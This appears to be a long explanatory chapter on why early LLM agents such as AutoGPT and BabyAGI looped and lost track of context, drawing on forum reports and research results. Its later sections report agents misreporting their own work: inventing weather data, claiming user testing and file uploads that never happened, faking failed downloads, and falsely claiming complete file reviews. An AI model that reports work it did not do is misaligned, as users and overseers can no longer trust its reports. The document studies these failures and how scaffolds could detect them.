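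Xiao had already made a good case in April that AutoGPT didn't need a vector database. Vector databases are built to search very large collections quickly, and AutoGPT's collections were tiny because each entry required a paid call to a model. At about $0.29 a step, even 1,000 entries would cost $288. Xiao calculated that an ordinary program could compare a query with 10,000 stored entries, one after another, in less than a second. A single call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds, so a faster database could not noticeably speed up the agent.

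This argument addresses search speed but not whether retrieved memories helped the model. According to RogerWoods, the project kept storing memories and their embeddings in a JSON file after it removed the databases, so it had not abandoned retrieval. Changing the database also did not affect the quality of the results, because a search with the wrong query returns the wrong entries from a local file just as it does from Pinecone.

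AutoGPT's maintainers also had doubts about retrieval. In a September 2023 discussion of the agent's performance, they wrote that a memory system uses more tokens and may improve results only in long runs, so for some uses it would not be worth the extra tokens. They wrote that a history too long for the context window could be either shortened, by compressing or cutting it, or stored so that the agent could retrieve the parts that seemed relevant. One developer proposed avoiding the problem by splitting a task until each part fitted into the window, then giving each part to a separate agent that needed little outside information. This works only if the parts are independent, and when AutoGPT's main agent gave work to helper agents, it could easily leave out something they needed.

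### What a larger window would have changed

A larger context window would have solved AutoGPT's most obvious problem. Fifty short steps take up about 20,000 tokens, and fifty steps with 1,000-token results take up about 65,000. By 2025, several models accepted prompts of a million tokens, so a scaffold could send the complete history of such a run without cutting or retrieval.

Sending everything has a price, however. If the instructions take up *F* tokens and each step adds *s*, the prompts over *n* steps contain

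*Fn* + *sn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 920 tokens of instructions and 400 per step, 50 steps require 536,000 tokens, or about $16 at GPT-4's price in 2023. A run of 100 steps requires almost four times as many and costs about $62. With truncation, the prompt stops growing once it is full, so each further step costs the same. The cuts that removed AutoGPT's past also kept its bill down, and a long run with full memory would have been expensive even if GPT-4 had accepted it.

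A larger context window would not have helped BabyAGI, because its scaffold left nearly all of the existing window empty. AutoGPT would also have needed code changes to use one. Its main loop would have stayed within 4,000 tokens until someone raised the limit, and the 2,500-token cap on instructions and memories was hard-coded.

A larger context window also doesn't ensure that a model will use all the text in it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that document. The models tended to answer best when it was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and did worse when it was in the middle.

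AutoGPT's programmers put the instruction to choose the next command last because, according to a comment in the main loop, the memories and earlier messages before it might "distract the AI". In a full AutoGPT prompt, the goals were at the beginning and the latest result was near the end. The retrieved memories and older steps, which recorded what the model had done earlier in a long task, were in between, where models of the time used information least reliably. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affected AutoGPT, and its prompts were short by later standards.

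Later models accept much longer prompts, but they do not use all of the text equally well. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in words that hardly overlapped with its wording, so that the model could not find it by matching words. Most of the models they tested became much less accurate well before the text reached their advertised context length. A scaffold for a long task therefore still has to select what the model sees, even when everything would fit.

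## Why the agents repeated themselves

An agent with no record of its earlier steps is likely to repeat them, and many AutoGPT users complained of this. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a self-described novice reported asking GPT-3.5 to act as an advertiser for a nonprofit. The agent proposed a sensible sequence that began with research on the organisation and went on to slogans, media channels and monitoring the campaign. It then repeated the research or brainstorming step more than 20 times in a row. The user tried "every way I can think of" to make it move on, without success.

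Another user asked AutoGPT to find a simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. It opened a page of quick recipes on the Food Network website, but its browsing command returned a message that the text did not provide information on finding such a recipe. The agent then searched the same site a few more times. In *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee quotes a Reddit user whose agent got stuck in a loop and made them "literally pay for it".

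These reports don't show how common loops were, because people whose runs went well had less reason to post. The notes on METR's twelve tasks are a better guide, and they mention a loop or a repeated mistake in 11 of 39 unfinished runs.

### The same prompt, the same reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The same prompt then produces the same reply, or nearly the same one.

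Suppose a scaffold shows the model only the task, the current web page and the most recent action, as WebArena's did. The task is to find a museum's opening hours, but the three buttons on the page do nothing.

| Step | Last action in the prompt | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | click "Visit" |
| 2 | click "Visit" | click "Search" |
| 3 | click "Search" | click "Menu" |
| 4 | click "Menu" | click "Visit" |
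| 5 | click "Visit" | click "Search" |

The prompt at step 5 is the same as at step 2, so the model gives the same reply and the agent repeats the same steps. Each action determines the next one. Visit leads to Search, Search leads to Menu, and Menu leads back to Visit. Each click is reasonable given what the prompt contains. But with *m* possible actions and a page that never changes, the agent must repeat an action within *m* + 1 steps, and from then on it is in a cycle.

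*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents working on a mechanical puzzle. They tried one joint, then a second, then a third, and then started over. The paper attributes this to the puzzle staying the same after a failed attempt, which gives the agent no new cue to try something else. Agents that received a noisier picture of the puzzle had fewer loops, which fits the explanation but is only a correlation.

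AutoGPT's prompts were never identical, because they included the date and time and usually some history. But the scaffold cut the history to a fixed length. If the history has room for *k* steps and the agent takes the same step *k* times with the same result, copies of that step fill it. If the model then chooses the step again, a new copy replaces the oldest one, and the history in the next prompt is unchanged. The vector store is unlikely to help, since it would mostly return more copies, leaving only the date and time to change.

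With GPT-3.5's limit, *k* was 1 for short steps. Taking the same step twice was enough to trap the agent, so forgetting could explain why the nonprofit's agent brainstormed 20 times in a row. With GPT-4's limit, *k* was about 11. An agent that repeated itself at the third or fourth short step still had every earlier attempt in its prompt, so something else must have caused the repetition.

### Repetition breeds repetition

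Language models tend to continue patterns already in their text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the openings of web documents and had it write up to 200 more tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages were repetitive, compared with 0.66% at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.28% of texts written by people.

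Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. This held for the great majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect more closely. It compared, for example, the probability the model assigned to "oranges" after "I love" and after "I love oranges. I love". The test covered 3,000 sentences, a third of which were random strings of words, and repeated each up to 100 times.

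After a sentence had appeared once, more than 90% of its tokens became more probable. Their probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were likely from the start, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a shortcut of copying whatever had followed the same words earlier.

The agents repeated themselves partly because of how their models were trained. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that models repeat themselves more when their training texts contain more repetition, and that making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem. The scaffold can make it worse. AutoGPT put each recent reply into the prompt twice, so a command the model had issued only once already looked repeated.

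The models in these experiments were much smaller than GPT-3.5, and they were continuing ordinary prose, not choosing commands. Stronger evidence about agents comes from ReAct, the method of alternating written thoughts with actions that many later agents adopted. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used it with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They read 50 of the runs that ended with a wrong answer or none and sorted them by cause:

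- 47% contained a reasoning error
- 29% had a correct answer that did not match the expected wording
- 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful

In many of the reasoning errors, the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Yao and colleagues did not count these cases separately, so loops could account for any share of the failures below 47%. Forgetting can't explain the loops, because each prompt contained all the earlier thoughts, actions and results. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, which is set in the program that runs the model.

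In a later log, from the thread *An infinite loop error when debugging* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, an agent had used the wrong format for an edit. It correctly identified the mistake and resolved to "update the import statement correctly this time", then wrote the same thought twice more, word for word. Users in the thread said they were running GPT-4o.

### No way out

An agent that detects a failure still needs something else to try. In the recipe run, AutoGPT got a message that the page had no answer, with no reason given. The page was probably a list of links to recipes, in which case the agent needed to open one of them. A message such as "This page lists recipes; follow a link to read one" would have suggested that step. The actual message left open whether to rephrase the question, try another page or give up.

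Xiao blamed the loops on AutoGPT having too few commands and on GPT-4 not being good enough at breaking a task down into the available ones. Xiao compared this to writing a messaging app in a programming language that has no functions for using a network. Missing commands explain why an agent can't finish a task, but not why it repeats a failed step when it could try a different approach or use AutoGPT's command for declaring the task complete. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, an investor's article from 2023, puts more weight on the model, which struggled to know when to "take a step back", and also mentions the lack of external feedback.

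AutoGPT's model could not ask for help, but the user could step in. By default, the program paused before each command so the user could approve it, quit or type feedback. The user could also approve a fixed number of commands in advance, and the program then ran them without pausing for review. Feedback did not always work, as the nonprofit's user found. Because GPT-3.5 had room for only a short history, an instruction to move on could drop out of the prompt within a step or two.

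Sometimes the agent gets no error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. Alex could not reply to a question sent to someone else, and nothing in the scaffold made the agent check whom it had asked.

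### Did better models stop looping?

METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper also compares failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers read a random sample of each model's failed runs and assigned each run one main cause of failure.

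| Main cause of failure | GPT-4, 31 failed runs | o1, 32 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition caused 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. If the two agents were equally prone to it, a gap this large in o1's favour would occur by chance in only about one in 500 such samples. The comparison is still imperfect, because the o1 agent solved more tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. It also gave up early twice as often, and some of those runs might have become loops if it had kept trying.

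The two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and the scaffold carried it out. o1 proposed six candidate commands, three of which had to ignore the current plan, and then scored all six. The scaffold carried out the one with the highest average score, so a repeated command had to outscore several alternatives. METR had switched scaffolds because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from its environment, so o1's low count may partly reflect the new scaffold.

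Kwa and colleagues read other runs and found evidence that the models themselves had improved. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all used the same scaffold as the older GPT-4. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and gave up after many failed attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also botched several edits, but then rewrote the whole file. The researchers found that models recovered from mistakes better from GPT-4o onward. Some users on the Cursor forum thought GPT-4o looped more than GPT-4, but they offered no counts.

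By 2026, repetition had become rarer in some settings but had not disappeared. *TIDE* (2026) found negligible looping across five environments in the largest models it tested, including Gemini and DeepSeek models. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop ratio of 32.0% in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. Within a model family, larger models looped less. Holtzman and colleagues had doubted that larger models alone would cure repetition under standard training. Modern models also get further training, so the *TIDE* result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

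Models also recover from loops less often when the task is harder. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models must get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Gemini 3 Pro went in circles on 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. On the hardest tasks, most models almost never recovered from a loop. The best recovery rates were 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Gemini 3 Pro.

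*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports much higher rates with a different measure, the share of tasks in which the agent called the same tool with identical arguments more than once. When Gemini-3-Flash chose one step at a time, as AutoGPT did, this happened in 30–45% of tasks on two sets of questions. When the same model planned the whole task in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. A single repeated call is much less serious than a night of looping, and the agent may still complete the task. But the large difference between the two scaffolds shows that repetition doesn't depend on the model alone.

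### Step limits

Limiting the number of steps is the simplest remedy, and it mainly saves money. At the speed and price that Xiao assumed for GPT-4, an agent left looping for eight hours would make 2,880 calls, costing about $830. A limit of 50 steps would keep the bill under $15, but the task would still be just as unfinished.

A tight step limit doesn't necessarily prevent many successes. Yao and colleagues stopped their agents after seven steps on one set of questions, and only 0.84% of the runs with correct answers were that long. When an agent reached the limit, the program switched to a second method: the model answered from memory 21 times, and the program took the most common answer. This raised the score from 27.4% to 35.1%. Most of the gain came from the second method, which scored 33.4% alone, but the limit determined when the program switched.

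Programmers still leave such limits out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The search tool flagged 74, of which 68 were real, and all 68 lacked a firm limit on repetition. In one project, the scaffold kept prompting the model for a plan until it received a reply it could read, with no limit on attempts.

### Repetition detectors

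Detecting repeated tool calls can stop a loop sooner than a step limit does. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for processing genetic data that watches for these repeats and then tells the model to stop and summarise its work. This message ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran until they reached the limit on calls. The result may not carry over to AutoGPT's loops. *RADAgent* attributes the repetition to the model not recognising when a task was complete. A request for a summary suits that problem well, but it would not have helped an agent find the recipe.

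The measured rate of repetition also depends on what counts as a repeat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) looked for the same tool call with the same arguments on at least three turns in a row, and found it in 12.4% of one model's runs. That test would miss the museum example, where no action occurs twice in a row, and an agent that brainstorms the same ideas in new words. Another model in the study kept returning to a plan that had already failed, which a check of tool calls alone might not reveal.

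A detector that only stops the run leaves the user with the original problem. Cursor has one, and users in *[BRICKED] Unrecoverable agent model looping detected* complained that it made the product impossible to work with. One asked for at least a button to continue. Restoring the agent's earlier state often doesn't help either. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed agent runs, and it judged that restoring the earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

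### More randomness

A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a different action when the prompt is identical. If the model chooses the looping action with probability *q* at each step, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *q*) steps to do something else, which is two steps when *q* is 0.5 and twenty when *q* is 0.95. But *q* probably doesn't stay constant. If commands behave like the sentences in Xu and colleagues' experiment, each copy in the prompt raises *q*, so a higher temperature works best before the loop has filled the history.

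Sampling more randomly can lead an agent to a different action, but that action may be no more useful, since no order of clicks on the broken museum page reveals the opening hours. Randomness also affects everything else the model writes. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's full range of probabilities, only 0.22% of passages were repetitive, but the text was often incoherent. AutoGPT also needed each reply in valid JSON, where one wrong character can make a command unreadable. Asking the model for several candidate commands, as METR did with o1, adds variety with less risk of breaking the format.

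### Clearer errors and better training

Better error messages and a command for asking the user would have given AutoGPT's model more options. Tool quality affects looping. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* found that agents planning one step at a time were especially likely to get stuck when their tools were less robust. But Gemini-3-Flash often repeated an identical call even after feedback that it had failed. The GPT-4o agent in the Cursor log had already correctly identified its formatting mistake, so a clearer message would not have given it any new information.

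Training can improve how a model responds to such messages. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it unless the probability it gave each new copy fell. The model then repeated itself less and wrote better text. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which tests agents on scientific tools, weaker models kept calling similar tools after an error. After the researchers trained a model on examples of scientific tool use, it made fewer calls on average and its accuracy rose by about 7%.

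## Claiming work that was not done, and failing to notice

*Hallucinated progress* is an agent's claim to have done work or obtained information when it had not. It is harder to spot in an agent's log than a loop, because a false report of finished work looks the same as a true one. AutoGPT and BabyAGI both made such claims and then built on them. Neither program checked the claims, and the models were poor at checking themselves.

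### A weather report without weather data

In LangChain's sample run, BabyAGI had no tool for looking up the weather and invented two conflicting temperature ranges for San Francisco. The code and the printed log also show how the first invention became a premise for later steps:

1. The scaffold gave the model the task of gathering data on the day's expected temperatures. The model replied "I have gathered data" and gave a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit.
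2. The scaffold saved this reply in the vector store as the task's result.
3. The task creation prompt presented the reply as the result of the last completed task and asked for new tasks based on it.
4. The model added tasks that took the forecast for granted, such as comparing the expected range with the historical average.
5. The next execution prompt listed the data gathering among the "previously completed tasks" and told the model to take these into account. The new task was to check current conditions. The model reported 65 degrees and clear skies, "According to the data I have gathered".

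The model output a false claim, just once, that data existed. The scaffold then passed this claim back to the model as a fact, so by the last step the prompt implied that the data existed.

BabyAGI's scaffold also had no way to record a failure. If the model had replied that it could not look up the weather, the scaffold would have saved that reply as the result and listed the task as completed.

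LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* followed up the sample run by letting the execution call search the web. The objective, the model settings and the prompts for creating and ordering tasks stayed the same. The earlier version "made stuff up", according to the introduction. With the search tool, the model reported a high of 67 degrees and a low of 49, exactly what the search had returned. The ranges invented in the earlier run had looked just as plausible, so a reader could not have told them from real data by their content.

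This was only one run, but it suggests that the missing tool caused most of the fabrication. Some errors remained. When a search returned "High 67F", the model reported the day's maximum as the current temperature. The answer also left out the humidity, which the task required, but the scaffold still counted the task as completed.

### User feedback and a file transfer that never happened

AutoGPT did have tools, but it still reported work it had not done. Avram Piltch described several cases in an article for Tom's Hardware in spring 2023. In one, he asked AutoGPT to write a Windows tutorial. After a first draft, the agent proposed testing the text on a sample group of users, and Piltch approved. About ten seconds later the agent wrote, "based on the feedback received, I have refined the tutorial", although the text had barely changed.

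The tutorial contained errors that any real tester would have found. It placed the Start button in the bottom-left corner, although Windows 11 puts it in the centre by default, and it confused the Start menu with Start 11, a separate program.

Piltch concluded that AutoGPT had asked no user other than itself, but he does not report which command it ran in those ten seconds. In the version of AutoGPT that the forum writer examined, the closest thing to a test group was a GPT helper agent, which would only have returned more model text.

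In another session, Piltch had AutoGPT design a three-page website for an invented company. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced files for all three pages. It had also written about uploading them to a web server, though as far as Piltch knew, it had no function for that, and he had given it no login details. It nonetheless wrote next that it should review its actions and focus on "our successes with FTP(S) transfer" (FTP is a method of sending files to a server).

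AutoGPT's memory may explain this claim. The scaffold saved the model's plans along with its commands, so an intention to upload the files could reappear in the next prompt. If no command result contradicted it, the model could catch the error only by noticing that the planned step had no matching record. The wording of the review also resembles AutoGPT's standing instruction to continuously "review and analyze" its actions. The model followed that instruction, but it reviewed its own text, which included things that had not happened.

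Piltch had told the agent that the company did not collect or sell user data. The privacy policy it wrote contained the sentence "We may collect, store, and use several types of personal information", followed by examples such as names and addresses. The main agent probably did not forget the rule, because AutoGPT's scaffold put the user's goals into each of its prompts. But it planned to have a helper create the web pages, and a helper knew only what the main agent wrote in its instructions, which may have left out the rule about user data. Even so, the main agent had the rule in its prompt and did not object to the finished policy.

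The home page included praise for a "team of experienced developers" that did not exist. Piltch accepted part of the blame because he had given AutoGPT few details about the company and it could not ask him for more.

### Criticism before the result

AutoGPT's designers tried to make the model check itself through a "criticism" field in every reply. But the model filled in this field before the scaffold ran the command, so it could only criticise the plan.

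*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* prints five replies from a run meant to produce a story about flowers, and in all five the criticism begins with "I should". GPT-4 wrote, for example, that it should not generate too many ideas, and twice that it should not be swayed by ratings alone. All five criticisms are about future work, and none evaluates whether the previous step succeeded.

That question would have been useful after the first command. GPT-4 had searched for types of flowers and their meanings, and the result listed seven kinds of rose and no other flower. GPT-4 began its next reply by stating that it had learned "some types of flowers and their meanings". Its criticism in that reply was about the number of story ideas.

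The self-criticism field came before the command, so a good objection could have changed the command. By the second step, the prompt also contained the result of the first, and the model could have used the field to examine it. But the format called only for "constructive self-criticism" and did not require the model to compare what the last command should have done with what it did.

Piltch found that AutoGPT often failed to meet the standards it set in this field. It wrote that the website's privacy policy had to be "absolutely accurate", but the resulting policy contradicted his instructions.

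A later step in the flower run shows how real outside feedback would have helped. GPT-4 wrote a Python program to pick a story idea, and several of the texts in it have apostrophes, as in "couple's", inside single quotation marks. Python treats such an apostrophe as the end of the text, so the program as posted would have stopped with an error. But AutoGPT only had a language model guess the program's output, which can easily miss an error that running the program would have revealed.

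AutoGPT's maintainers wrote in their September 2023 discussion of the agent's performance that agents quite commonly fail to notice when an action has not had the intended result and "continue executing as if all is fine". They added that this can lead to hallucinations.

### Experiments on self-correction

Three groups of experiments in autumn 2023 tested whether models such as GPT-4 could find their own mistakes. None used AutoGPT, but they isolated the ability its criticism field depended on.

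In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again based on the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). In a second version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the reviews as soon as they matched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

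| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With reviews stopped at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Self-review lowered every test score. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its drop there amounts to 13 questions.

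A little arithmetic shows why reviewing is risky for a model that is usually right. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it breaks a correct one. The review then changes the score by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*.

The change is positive only if *r*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy on GSM8K, the model would have to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a correct one. Stopping at the correct answer sets *b* to zero, so the score can't fall. Huang and colleagues did not count the gains in the last column as self-correction, because the program used the known answers to check the model's.

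The wording of the review request mattered too. In the printed examples, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a neutral request that allowed for the answer being correct, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds. AutoGPT's instruction to criticise itself "constantly" was closer to the harmful wording used with GPT-3.5.

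In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points share one. Solutions are very easy to check, because a program can go through the connections one at a time. GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small networks correctly at the first attempt. When a second GPT-4 call checked each solution and sent back criticism, for up to 15 rounds, only one of the 100 final answers was correct.

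GPT-4 found a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 cases, but the GPT-4 call that checked the answers accepted none of them. In 39 of these cases, it reported false conflicts between points that were unconnected or had different colours, and the process continued past the solution. With a reliable program as the checker, the success rate rose to nearly 40%.

GPT-4 made the opposite mistake on a different problem, approving plans that did not work. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, where the task is to plan how to move blocks from one arrangement to another. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when a planning program checked them. When checking its own plans, GPT-4 rejected one of the 55 valid final plans but approved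 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so about two in five of the plans it approved were wrong.

Both kinds of error fit the agents' behaviour. An imaginary file transfer passes as a success if the checker approves nearly everything, and an agent keeps revising work that was already good enough if the checker always finds fault. GPT-4 made either error depending on the task, so no simple correction, such as telling it to be stricter, would have worked everywhere.

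The rise from 40 to 55 in Blocksworld is the only gain from self-checking in these experiments, and Valmeekam and colleagues cautioned that it might come from the extra attempts. The colouring results support that explanation. Stechly and colleagues found that simply telling the model to try again worked nearly as well as listing every error. Fifteen independent attempts, with a program picking out any correct one, also reached 40%. The outside checker helped mainly by ending the attempts once an answer was correct.

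### Why Reflexion improved

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023) seems to contradict these findings. Its agent attempted a task and, if it failed, wrote a short account of what had gone wrong. The scaffold then restarted the task with that account in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

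One of the household runs contains a small case of hallucinated progress. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then walked to desk 2. The game listed no lamp there, but the agent wrote that it had now found one. It tried twice to switch the lamp on, and both times the game returned "Nothing happens". After this attempt at the task failed, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there first, and its second attempt at the task succeeded.

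The agent did not discover the failure by itself, though the example so far looks like successful self-criticism. The game reports when a task is complete, and Reflexion's scaffold also ended an attempt if the agent had taken more than 30 actions or had repeated one action with the same response for more than three cycles. The model wrote its account only after a clear signal of failure, drawing on what the game had shown it, whereas AutoGPT wrote its criticism before the result.

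The same holds for the other tests. On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one between attempts, and Huang and colleagues found that the gains from such methods vanished without those answers. On the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them and returned the results. Shinn and colleagues took their method apart on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

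| Tests run on the code | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection helped when the agent had tests, but made the results worse without them, as self-review did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, and it damaged some that did. Each difference of eight percentage points is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little. The benefit of written reflection is also hard to reconcile with the finding that detailed criticism hardly helped in graph colouring. But the results all indicate that a model's comments on its work help little, or do harm, unless something else shows whether the work succeeded.

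Poor outside feedback can also mislead an agent. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The agent submitted these faulty programs after they passed its tests. In an online shopping simulation, the agent did not improve after four attempts and wrote no useful reflections, so Shinn and colleagues ended the test.

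AutoGPT could have used some of this. It had a command that ran Python files, and its scaffold could have checked that a promised file existed. But Reflexion depends on restarting a task from the same state, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but often isn't in the real world, where an agent cannot take back a tweet. AutoGPT also wiped its memory by default when it restarted.

### Self-checking by later models

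Models since 2024 often reason at length before they answer, and they check earlier steps as part of that reasoning. Their ability to do this has improved, though unevenly. *RiddleBench* (2025) tested how well QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, could judge flawed reasoning. It identified the flaws in 44.1% of cases when another model had written the reasoning, but in only 17.3% when the reasoning was its own. A separate checker might therefore catch more errors than self-review, although 44.1% is still a poor rate.

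How well self-correction works depends heavily on the type of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found self-correction without outside feedback highly effective on SAT problems, where the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Graph colouring is closely related to SAT, so newer models appear to have gained an ability that GPT-4 lacked, though nobody ran both on the same problems. Across a wider set of tasks, the gains were larger when solutions were easy to verify and when the task needed more reasoning. On tasks with neither property, self-correction barely helped or lowered the score. It is hard to verify whether a web page describes a company well, and AutoGPT's users mostly asked for work of that kind.

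Training can improve self-checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on verification. The weakness seen in the 2023 experiments therefore came partly from how developers had trained the models.

Outside feedback still works better than self-correction in the available comparisons. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compared self-correction with external or stronger feedback in arithmetic, common sense, planning and programming. Self-correction gave mixed and often negative results, while external or stronger feedback improved the score in every comparison. In one example, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people. Many of the underlying studies used models from 2023, so they may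 understate what current models can do alone.

### False reports by current agents

Better reasoning has not ended hallucinated progress. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave eleven agents simple tasks with broken tools or missing files. When a download failed, an agent could make up the file's contents, save them under the expected name and report success to the user. All eleven agents showed this kind of behaviour. Faking a download resembles AutoGPT's imaginary file transfer, but it is harder to detect because a file exists afterwards.

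The scaffold strongly affects how often this happens. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response identified the failure. When it did, the agents reported the problem honestly. Adding a sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold, but none of the nine production prompts in the paper's audit told the agent what to do when a tool failed. BabyAGI's execution prompt lacked such an instruction too. Nobody seems to have tested whether one sentence would have stopped GPT-3.5 from inventing the weather, and a weaker model might have ignored it.

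Agents also make false claims when nothing is broken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviews of file collections, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's context window, so forgetting cannot explain any false claims. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent, and a language model then compared the agent's report with this record. The table shows five of the models, with 100 runs each, and the total for all twelve.

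| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading, counting reports that did not mention the unopened files. The closer parallel to AutoGPT is the 35.9% of runs with an outright false claim. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

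These agents did real work and overstated its extent, whereas BabyAGI reported work it could not have started. The cause may also differ. Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that training models by reward makes them favour whatever looks successful to a grader. The scaffold alone can't explain the results, because the eight commercial models ran in four command-line programs made by the models' developers, and false claims appeared in all of them.

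A scaffold could still catch many such claims. Smyth and colleagues used an ordinary program to read the log of an agent's tool calls and identify which files it had opened. AutoGPT's scaffold ran every command itself, so it could have kept a similar log and compared it with the model's statements. This check would have exposed the imaginary file transfer with almost no extra work, because the log would have contained no upload command.

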